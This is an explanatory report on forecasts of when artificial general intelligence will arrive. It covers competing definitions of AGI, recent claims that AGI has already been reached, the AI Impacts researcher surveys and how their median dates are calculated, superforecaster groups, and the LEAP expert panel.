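# Timelines to artificial general intelligence and the evidence behind them

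## What a timeline to AGI forecasts, and in what terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. A timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* explains that the word is now so common in the field that people in AI will answer the question "what is your timeline?" with a date for AGI. The answer can be a single year or, more fully, the probability that AGI will arrive by each year, for example a 10% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2040. To interpret these numbers, a reader has to know what the forecaster would accept as AGI and what probability the headline year corresponds to.

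### The systems in question

Most current forecasts concern language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text from the web, books and computer code. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that did come next would have had a higher probability. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, which takes a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning. It is still a poor assistant at that point, so developers train it further on examples of good answers.

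Developers usually add reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error. The system chooses actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned higher rewards. For a language model, the action is a piece of writing. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program the model wrote passes its tests. RL is older than language models, and researchers used it to build game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, which played only Go.

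Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for training is six FLOP per parameter per token, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An agent is a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal and responds to what happens. A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software, called a "harness", that carries out parts of the text as commands, such as running a search or a program, and returns the results for the model to read before its next step.

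A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score AI systems. In the early versions of ARC-AGI, a benchmark by the researcher François Chollet, each task shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after a change, and the test-taker must work out the rule behind it and apply it to a new grid (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). A benchmark score measures performance on its own tasks clearly, but it stops being informative once the best systems near full marks. That often happens within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND.

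### Why AGI has no agreed test

Alan Turing proposed the best-known test in 1950. A machine passes if a judge who reads a typed conversation cannot reliably tell the machine from the person. But people are easy to fool. In the 1960s Eliza, a chatbot with hard-coded rules and a therapist's manner, persuaded some users that it understood them, and in 2014 Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that could do little else, officially passed a live Turing test competition, as Kahn recounts.

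Mark Gubrud, a graduate student, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper for a nanotechnology conference. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in the early 2000s, when he and colleagues wanted a name for systems unlike the single-task programs of the day. Legg has since described AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. That description doesn't specify which things, or whether "people" means the average adult, a well-educated one, or the best expert in each field.

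*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, reviews nine existing definitions and finds that these choices differ in nearly every one. A newer framework from the same company, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), finds that existing tests still miss much of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. It proposes testing systems on ten mental faculties and comparing their results with those of a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education.

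### The main definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This ties the term to something economists already measure, but it puts no number on "most". Morris and colleagues also object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined economic value.

Surveys of AI researchers use stricter definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while full automation of labour means that every occupation is fully automatable. The median answers in a 2023 survey were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, although the dates should be close because, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out, occupations are bundles of tasks. The definition of HLMI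 also varies. Sarma and colleagues explain it in one place as machines outperforming humans at every task, and in another as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical human. The second definition is much easier to meet and comes from an older survey.

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, defines AGI with a checklist so that its question can eventually be settled. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the prediction site Manifold. The same system must also show general robotic skill, answer expert-level questions across many fields, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems. 80,000 Hours considers this checklist both too strict and too lax. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so the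 robotics requirement could delay a "yes" until long after machines can do most remote office work. But the checklist doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Morris and colleagues define levels of AGI rather than a single threshold. A general system is "Emerging" if it equals or somewhat beats an unskilled person, "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and "Expert" if it reaches the 90th. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the levels above these as the 99th percentile and "Superhuman", which means outperforming all humans. The percentiles are based on people who have the relevant skill, so a model's English prose is compared with that of fluent writers. Morris and colleagues also use the levels to compare existing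 definitions of AGI, placing one at Emerging, several at Competent, and the one in OpenAI's charter at the 99th percentile.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Borrowing from intelligence testing, it divides this standard into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each is worth 10%, and a total of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. These scores are a year old, and neither model is a current leading system. One weakness of adding up the scores is that a model could reach 90% while lacking one ability entirely. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequacy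 in every domain, and it varies the averaging formula accordingly. Under a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, GPT-5's single zero would reduce its total from 57% to zero.

| Definition | What would count as success | Does physical work count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Autonomous systems outperform people at most economically valuable work | Unclear |
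| HLMI | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Yes |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation is fully automatable | Yes |
| Metaculus checklist | One system passes all four tests | Yes |
| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Median skilled adult or better on most cognitive tasks | No |
| AGI score (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A well-educated adult's level in all ten abilities | No |

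Definitions explain only part of the disagreement about dates. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and see the same data still reach very different conclusions.

### Capability, deployment and economic change

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built the system), when it enters widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity, labour markets or national security. They say that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

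The length of the gaps is disputed. American factories began adopting electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across whole sectors. Software spreads faster; ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months of its launch. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* argues that generality alone does not produce the last stage, because a technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to further inventions.

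Morris and colleagues define AGI by capability alone, because laws, ethics and social resistance can delay the use of a system that is technically able to do the work. But capability is harder to observe than deployment. Laboratory tests can establish narrow skills, but they may not establish broad real-world competence. Full automation of labour is also defined by capability, at least by its wording, which concerns jobs that machines could do. Sarma and colleagues describe it as requiring economic deployment, and anyone who reads it that way will expect a later date.

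One definition is purely commercial. Kahn, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft treated AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Under that clause, a very lucrative narrow product could count as AGI even though a fully general system with thin margins would not.

### Claims that AGI has already arrived

In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models of the time were already AGI, because the models could discuss almost any subject and attempt a very wide range of tasks. Their argument is plausible if generality is the only test. Morris and colleagues replied that AGI also requires performance, which a system lacks if it can attempt mathematics but is not reliably correct. They rated the same models "Emerging".

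Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that "we've achieved AGI". The podcaster Lex Fridman had just offered him an unusual standard for AGI, whether AI could start and grow a technology company worth $1 billion. Huang pointed out that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable. Kahn notes that in the same conversation Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

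Huang repeated the claim in September 2026 about OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, this time without mentioning the billion-dollar company (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of the same release: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Both have a commercial interest in the answer. The published evidence is impressive but needs careful reading. On ARC-AGI-3, an interactive successor to the grid puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

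Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that by the well-educated-adult standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had spent three hours supervising an AI while it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify, but he used GPT-5.6, so his trial is weak evidence about Astra. Sceptics can also set the bar to suit their views, just as enthusiasts can. A ten-point list by the AI critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, meant to make the well-educated-adult standard concrete, includes an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which most well-educated adults could not write.

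On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Two days later Elon Musk declared that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, had arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), his post named no model and presented no specific evidence. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. Applied to AGI, LeCun's objection would be decisive under HLMI, which covers every task, but irrelevant under the definitions of Morris or Hendrycks and their colleagues, which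 leave out physical skill.

### How to read a probability curve

Once a forecaster has fixed a definition of AGI, the forecast can be written as a cumulative probability, F(t) = P(T ≤ t), where T is the year AGI arrives. F(t) is the chance that AGI has arrived by the end of year t. Plotted against t, it forms a curve that can only rise or stay level, and that need not reach 100%, because AGI may never arrive. The chance that AGI arrives within a given period is the curve's height at the end of the period minus its height at the start, so the curve is steepest where arrival is most likely.

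Here is an invented forecast, made at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that AGI does not arrive before 2100.

| Years | Chance in each year | Cumulative chance at end | Same, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| 2028 | 6% | 9% | 11% |
| 2029 | 8% | 17% | 21% |
| 2030 | 7% | 24% | 30% |
| 2031 | 5% | 29% | 36% |
| 2032 | 4% | 33% | 41% |
| 2033–2034 | 3% | 39% | 49% |
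| 2035 | 3% | 42% | 53% |
| 2036–2039 | 2% | 50% | 63% |
| 2040–2099 | 0.5% | 80% | 100% |

The most likely single year is 2029, with an 8% chance. The median, the year by which the cumulative chance reaches 50%, is 2039. A forecaster may instead report a median conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Each cumulative figure is then divided by 80%, the total chance of arrival in that period, and the result first passes 50% in 2035. The same forecast could therefore be reported as predicting AGI in 2029, 2035 or 2039. It has no average arrival year if it gives any probability to AGI never arriving.

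Medians also move when nobody has changed their mind. If 2030 ends without AGI, the forecaster must remove the 24% assigned to the years through 2030 and rescale the remaining 76%. The new median is 2063, the year when the old curve reached 62%. The jump is so large because this invented curve is nearly flat after 2039, so a small change in probability shifts the median by decades. For someone deciding what to have ready by 2030, the 24% is more useful than any median.

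Real forecasts also spread further after the median than before it. On 26 October 2026, the Metaculus median for the "first general AI system" was 8 November 2030. The middle half of the probability ran from March 2028, less than three years before the median, to October 2036, almost six years after it. The median for "weakly general" AI, a companion question with easier tests, was 3 September 2027.

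### Where the probabilities come from

In a RAND review, Sarma and colleagues sort the main methods into expert surveys, crowd forecasts and prediction markets, models that project computing power, and extrapolation from measured trends. Other forecasters start from the base rate of comparable breakthroughs, from interest rates, or from records of how much AI speeds up work inside AI companies. Some simulate the automation of AI research and define their own milestones, such as the Automated Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher and Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Sarma and colleagues endorse no date, and language models drafted most of the review's prose under human direction and checking, so it is more useful as a guide to the methods than as further evidence for any forecast. Their main criticism applies to every method, because the field has no resolved AGI forecasts that could be used to check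 anyone's calibration.

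## Surveys of AI researchers

The most direct way to forecast AGI is to ask AI researchers. They know the technology and have watched it improve, but Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) warn in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that AI experts may have no particular skill at forecasting. Anyone running a survey must also decide who counts as an expert, and early surveys show how much that choice can matter.

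In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which reports the results, used the easier definition of HLMI, which covers most professions rather than every task. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. But only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors, while 72 had taken part in a conference on AGI, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Most AI research at the time concerned narrow programs, and people who attend an AGI conference may well think AGI is closer than their colleagues do.

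*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed attendees of three conferences in 2018 about when AI could automate most of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median forecast was a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of those tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50 years. Attendees of the one conference devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates than attendees of the two general conferences and were more certain of them. The median wait doubled between 90% and 99% of tasks, so forecasts may be later still for definitions of AGI that require every task.

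### How the AI Impacts survey works

The best-known dates for AGI come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run four times under Katja Grace. AI Impacts emails the survey to people who recently published at leading academic venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were NeurIPS and ICML, the two big machine-learning conferences, and since 2023 the list has included three more conferences and a journal.

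The questionnaire covers dozens of milestones, from folding laundry to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). For HLMI, respondents must "think feasibility, not adoption", ignore work for which being human is an inherent advantage, such as serving on a jury, and assume that science continues without major disruption. The resulting forecast is therefore conditional and should exclude any risk the respondent sees of war or a long halt to research.

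AI Impacts asks every timing question in two forms and randomly assigns each respondent to one. Half see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take for the milestone to become that likely. The other half see three periods and estimate the probability that the milestone will arrive within each. A person with a clear forecast should describe the same probability curve either way. Adamczewski (2024) lists the unprocessed answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from 2023 in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

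| What AI Impacts asked about HLMI | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 years |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 years |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 years |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% |

Respondents asked to name a year gave timelines half as long as those asked to name a probability. The first group put a 10% chance five years away and a 50% chance 20 years away, while the second put them at ten and 40 years. Respondents asked for a year also gave earlier dates for single occupations. When asked about 2043, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could fully replace retail salespeople by then. Among those asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

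Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and found the same ratio for HLMI, with a 50% chance in 17 years under one form of the question and 34 under the other. Earlier rounds of the survey had also shown the effect. The researchers do not know which form is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. That is a reasonable compromise, but the headline year then lies between two answers and depends partly on the weighting.

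### From individual answers to a headline year

Each respondent supplies only three points, and the analysts need a whole curve. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable parameters, one for shape and one for scale. If a respondent's three points are probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ at times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the analysts choose the gamma curve F that makes this sum as small as possible:

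(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. This counts as a small error under the formula because the gap is less than ten percentage points, yet it reduces the chance of a longer wait from 10% to 0.02%. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. When he replaced them all with curves that pass through every point, the combined result barely changed. A gamma curve also always approaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view that HLMI may never arrive.

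The next step matters much more. For each calendar year, the analysts take the mean of all the respondents' probabilities, which produces a single curve. The published "median" is the year in which that curve reaches 50%. Readers can easily mistake it for the year a typical researcher would name, but the two can be far apart. The following example uses three invented respondents answering in 2026.

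| Chance of HLMI by | Ana | Ben | Carla | Mean of the three | Median of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 40% | 5% | 0% | 15% | 5% |
| 2035 | 50% | 20% | 0% | 23% | 20% |
| 2045 | 70% | 50% | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| 2060 | 80% | 68% | 2% | 50% | 68% |
| 2100 | 95% | 90% | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| 2150 | 99% | 97% | 50% | 82% | 97% |

Ana's median year is 2035, Ben's is 2045 and Carla's is 2150, so the median of their medians is 2045. The averaged curve is only at 40% in that year, because Carla's probability is still zero, and it does not reach 50% until 2060. The two methods therefore give dates 15 years apart from the same forecasts.

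Taking the mean of the years would be worse. The mean is 2077 here, and it would be 2193 if Carla had said 2500. Extreme answers can distort the mean in real surveys too. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of full automation of labour, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years.

The example also shows a pattern that Adamczewski found in all six milestones he compared. The average probability is higher than the median in early years, because a few people like Ana expect early arrival, and lower in later years, because a few people like Carla still give low probabilities. The median curve is therefore steeper, which makes it look more confident.

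Neither method is clearly right. The median doesn't reflect how extreme the outlying opinions are, and someone planning for an early arrival may want to know that a minority takes it seriously. The mean changes little when a low forecast becomes much lower. The average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and if the first forecast drops tenfold to 0.1%, the average only falls to 5.05%. Adamczewski uses the median mainly because it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities or years, and he has very low confidence that it improves on the mean. He also merges the answers about HLMI with those about full automation because he considers them two versions of one question. These choices change the 2023 result a good deal.

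| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, averaged curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, averaged curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions merged, median curve | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The published date for full automation was 2116, slightly later than in his version. The year 2843 comes from averaging respondents' probabilities. Most respondents consider full automation nearly certain by 2500, but enough still give it a low probability to keep the mean down.

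None of these curves shows how widely researchers disagree. In Adamczewski's merged analysis, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance of automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. The narrow band around the averaged curve in the published charts shows how precisely the survey measured the average. With enough respondents, it would be narrow however widely they disagreed.

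### Four rounds, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts conducted its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports that the team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
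|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, puts full automation 122 years from 2016, in 2138. AI Impacts first published the HLMI date from the 2022 survey as 2059, then changed it to 2060 after cleaning the data again.

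Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that drop reflect the passage of time, and the forecast date itself moved 19 years earlier. Almost none of that change came before 2022. A separate survey from 2019 is consistent with this. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues (2022) resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents and found that their combined forecast had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the shift to be statistically significant. Researchers surveyed for the first time gave 2060, but for a somewhat easier standard: machines that can collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks.

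The forecast date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The obvious explanation is the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the interim. The 2023 survey also drew on six venues rather than two, but Grace and colleagues found that the wider sample had no notable effect on opinion.

It is harder to see what respondents had changed their minds about. The 2022 and 2023 questionnaires shared 32 narrower tasks, and the expected dates for these moved only one year earlier on average, with 11 moving later. If researchers had based their HLMI forecasts on views about particular skills, one would expect the dates for those skills to have moved by closer to 13 years, as the HLMI forecast did. The HLMI forecast seems to reflect a broader impression of how fast the field is moving.

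The date by which respondents gave full automation a 10% chance has also moved less than the 50% date. It was 2036 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2023 survey, while the 50% date moved 22 years earlier.

The 2024 answers were already old when AI Impacts published them. Respondents had not seen GPT-5 or the 2026 models that prompted claims of AGI. A new round might well produce earlier dates, as the last two did, but no published results yet confirm this.

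### Two questions that should have one answer

In every round, respondents predicted that full automation of labour would come decades after HLMI. The gap was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. This is hard to make sense of, because occupations are made up of tasks, so full automation should come no later than HLMI.

The contrast is clearer in the unprocessed answers. In 2023 the median answer was a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, but only a 10% chance of full automation within 50 years.

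In *AI Impacts Survey*, his commentary on the 2023 results, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether respondents really expect AI that does everything better than people to go largely unused for several generations, as the two dates would imply if both were correct. For two of those generations, AI would also be doing AI research better and more cheaply than people, without ever mastering the last few occupations. Few researchers can have had that future in mind. Individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves, however, because AI Impacts often gives different versions of a question to different random groups. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about full automation.

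Grace and colleagues say that they do not know what causes the gap, and they list several candidates:

- Only the HLMI question includes the instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted. To explain a gap of 69 years this way, respondents would have to expect a very serious disruption.
- The question about full automation comes at the end of a series. Respondents have just estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and have named an occupation that they expect to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may bring obstacles to mind that the phrase "every task" does not.
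- Respondents may read "occupation" as including physical work and "task" as excluding it.
- They may be forecasting when employers will replace workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

The occupations that respondents named as the last to be automated are weak evidence against the physical explanation. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. AI researchers tended to think of jobs somewhat like their own, which need little manual skill. The order of the questions seems to deserve more attention, since AI Impacts could test its effect directly by asking a random group about full automation without first asking about specific occupations.

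Most people hear only the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found that six gave only the HLMI figure, one gave both that and the figure for full automation, and 13 gave neither. AI Impacts acknowledged the problem in its first summary of the 2022 survey, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which described the HLMI date as "biasedly" leaving out the answers about full automation.

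The gap is good evidence that many respondents have no settled forecast. They seem to form one when asked, and the wording of the question influences it. Adamczewski grants that a purist could call expert opinion undefined or unstable. He still merges the answers, because people who need a forecast need some number and because AI Impacts already merges the two forms of each question. The merged date of 2073 is a usable summary, but neither group of respondents gave that date.

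Changes over time are more informative than the dates themselves, because the wording of the HLMI question stayed almost the same from round to round and any bias it introduces should affect each round in a similar way. Since 2022, the date for HLMI has moved 18 years earlier and the date for full automation 66 years earlier. It is fairly safe to conclude that researchers now expect advanced AI sooner than they did, but not that they expect it in 2042.

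### Who replies

The share of invited researchers who answer has halved since 2016, to about one in ten. People with strong views about advanced AI may be more likely to take part, which could skew the results. If half of all researchers expected HLMI soon, and 14% of them replied compared with 7% of the rest, two thirds of the answers would come from people who expect it soon.

In the peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues reply that they took significant steps to limit and measure bias, and that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. The similar rates rule out some kinds of bias that could have mattered. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia, for example, expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so a large imbalance by region would have shifted the result. But the team can only check characteristics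 it can know about people who never answered, so enthusiasts may still have been more likely to reply, which is the bias critics worry about most. If enthusiasts in every region and at every career stage were twice as likely to reply, all the groups would still show similar response rates.

Each round also recruits a new sample of respondents, so results can change between rounds partly because different people answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) instead uses a standing panel of experts.

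A higher response rate would not fix another gap in the sample. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the AI Impacts team draws its list, as the team acknowledges, according to Portfolio. These researchers see the newest systems first. Including more of them would probably make the forecast dates earlier, given how optimistic the companies' leaders are in public, but their employers also profit from the belief that AGI is near. The optimists have predicted recent progress fairly well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts' forecasts for the past 18 months were too slow, while company leaders' forecasts were only slightly too fast.

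### Are current methods enough?

Some surveys cover how AGI might come about, but people often quote the results as if they were timelines. The most widely cited is from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society. Its presidential panel on the future of AI research published a report in March 2025 that drew on answers from 475 people. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to succeed in producing AGI, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

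The question didn't specify a date, so a respondent could think that AGI needs one new idea and that somebody will have it next year. The answer also depends on what "current approaches" covers. In early 2025 developers were beginning to train language models with much more reinforcement learning, which one researcher might count as a current approach and another as the new idea AGI needed. The 76% is therefore evidence of doubt about a particular route to AGI, and it is compatible with almost any timeline.

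Respondents to a newer poll combined these views. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained to do.

| When will AGI arrive? | Share of respondents |
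|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% |
| Within two years | 24.3% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% |
| It is impossible | 3.9% |

The remaining 30% gave none of these four answers. In the same poll, 52.4% said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said that current methods are sufficient, and 26.2% said that they might be. Of the 103 respondents, 68 thought that AGI exists or will arrive within five years and 54 thought that it needs a breakthrough, so at least 19 thought both. Some of them may expect the breakthrough soon, and others may believe that it has already happened.

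The middle answer in this poll is three to five years, or roughly 2029 to 2031, more than a decade before the HLMI date from AI Impacts. Much of the difference could come from the poll's definition, which doesn't require machines to do physical work, cost less than human workers, or outperform them at every task. Almost two years of progress also separate the two sets of answers.

The poll's main weakness is its sample. Of the 103 people Cybernews polled, 23 (22.3%) think that AGI exists. Even if the respondents had been drawn at random, the 95% margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. They instead chose to take part in an online poll, and the margin doesn't account for how they differ from people who did not. The entry requirement was also loose, since contributing to a preprint (a paper that has not been peer reviewed) was enough to qualify. The result shows that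 some published researchers believe AGI has arrived, but it can't be used to estimate how common the belief is in the field.

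## Forecasting panels, superforecasters and prediction platforms

People who answer one-off surveys about AGI rarely find out how accurate their answers were. The organisers of forecasting panels try to fix this. They choose participants for their expertise or past accuracy, return to the same people with new questions, ask for written reasons, and score the forecasts once the outcome is known. Prediction platforms such as Metaculus also score their users, but anyone can join and revise their forecasts at any time.

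### What superforecasting is

A common way to score a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasters gain nothing by exaggerating, because someone who believes the chance is q but reports p has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = q. Some questions are much easier than others, so a score means little on its own. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, organisers can only rank forecasters against each other.

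Superforecasters are people who finished near the top of such rankings. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, which ran tournaments on geopolitical questions in the early 2010s. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That advantage is large, but it concerns events less than a year away. Nobody has a comparable record on questions that take decades to resolve, because such tournaments have existed for only about 15 years.

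Superforecasters also disagree about AGI. In a 2022 tournament, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048, according to 80,000 Hours. In January 2023, eight members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, gave an average of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, and Samotsvety's members had studied AI more closely. Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI only by a demanding Turing test, in which the machine competes with a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who can consult experts. The lack of a robotics requirement may explain part of the gap, although 80,000 Hours treats both groups as having used the same definition, the Metaculus checklist.

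Samotsvety's headline median of 2041 is the mean of eight individual medians, which run from 2034 to 2060. The median of the eight is 2038, and two late answers make the mean three years later. The group warns that its record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within 12 months, and that members who find AI important may have been more likely to take part. The forecast is almost four years old.

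### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Its early membership included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer its questions.

Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, whose staff are probably underrepresented in surveys of published researchers. But profession seems to have made little difference. In the first three waves, 32 of 408 comparisons between expert groups showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Twenty people are too few to show much about company insiders.

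Individual experts still disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

The Institute uses a standing panel, so it can check whether the same people have changed their minds. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale that runs to 10, with electricity at 8. The experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

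LEAP's AGI forecast comes from its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panellists will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expect this, assuming that it happens. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
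- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives a different threshold, the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This higher standard of skill could justify a later date.

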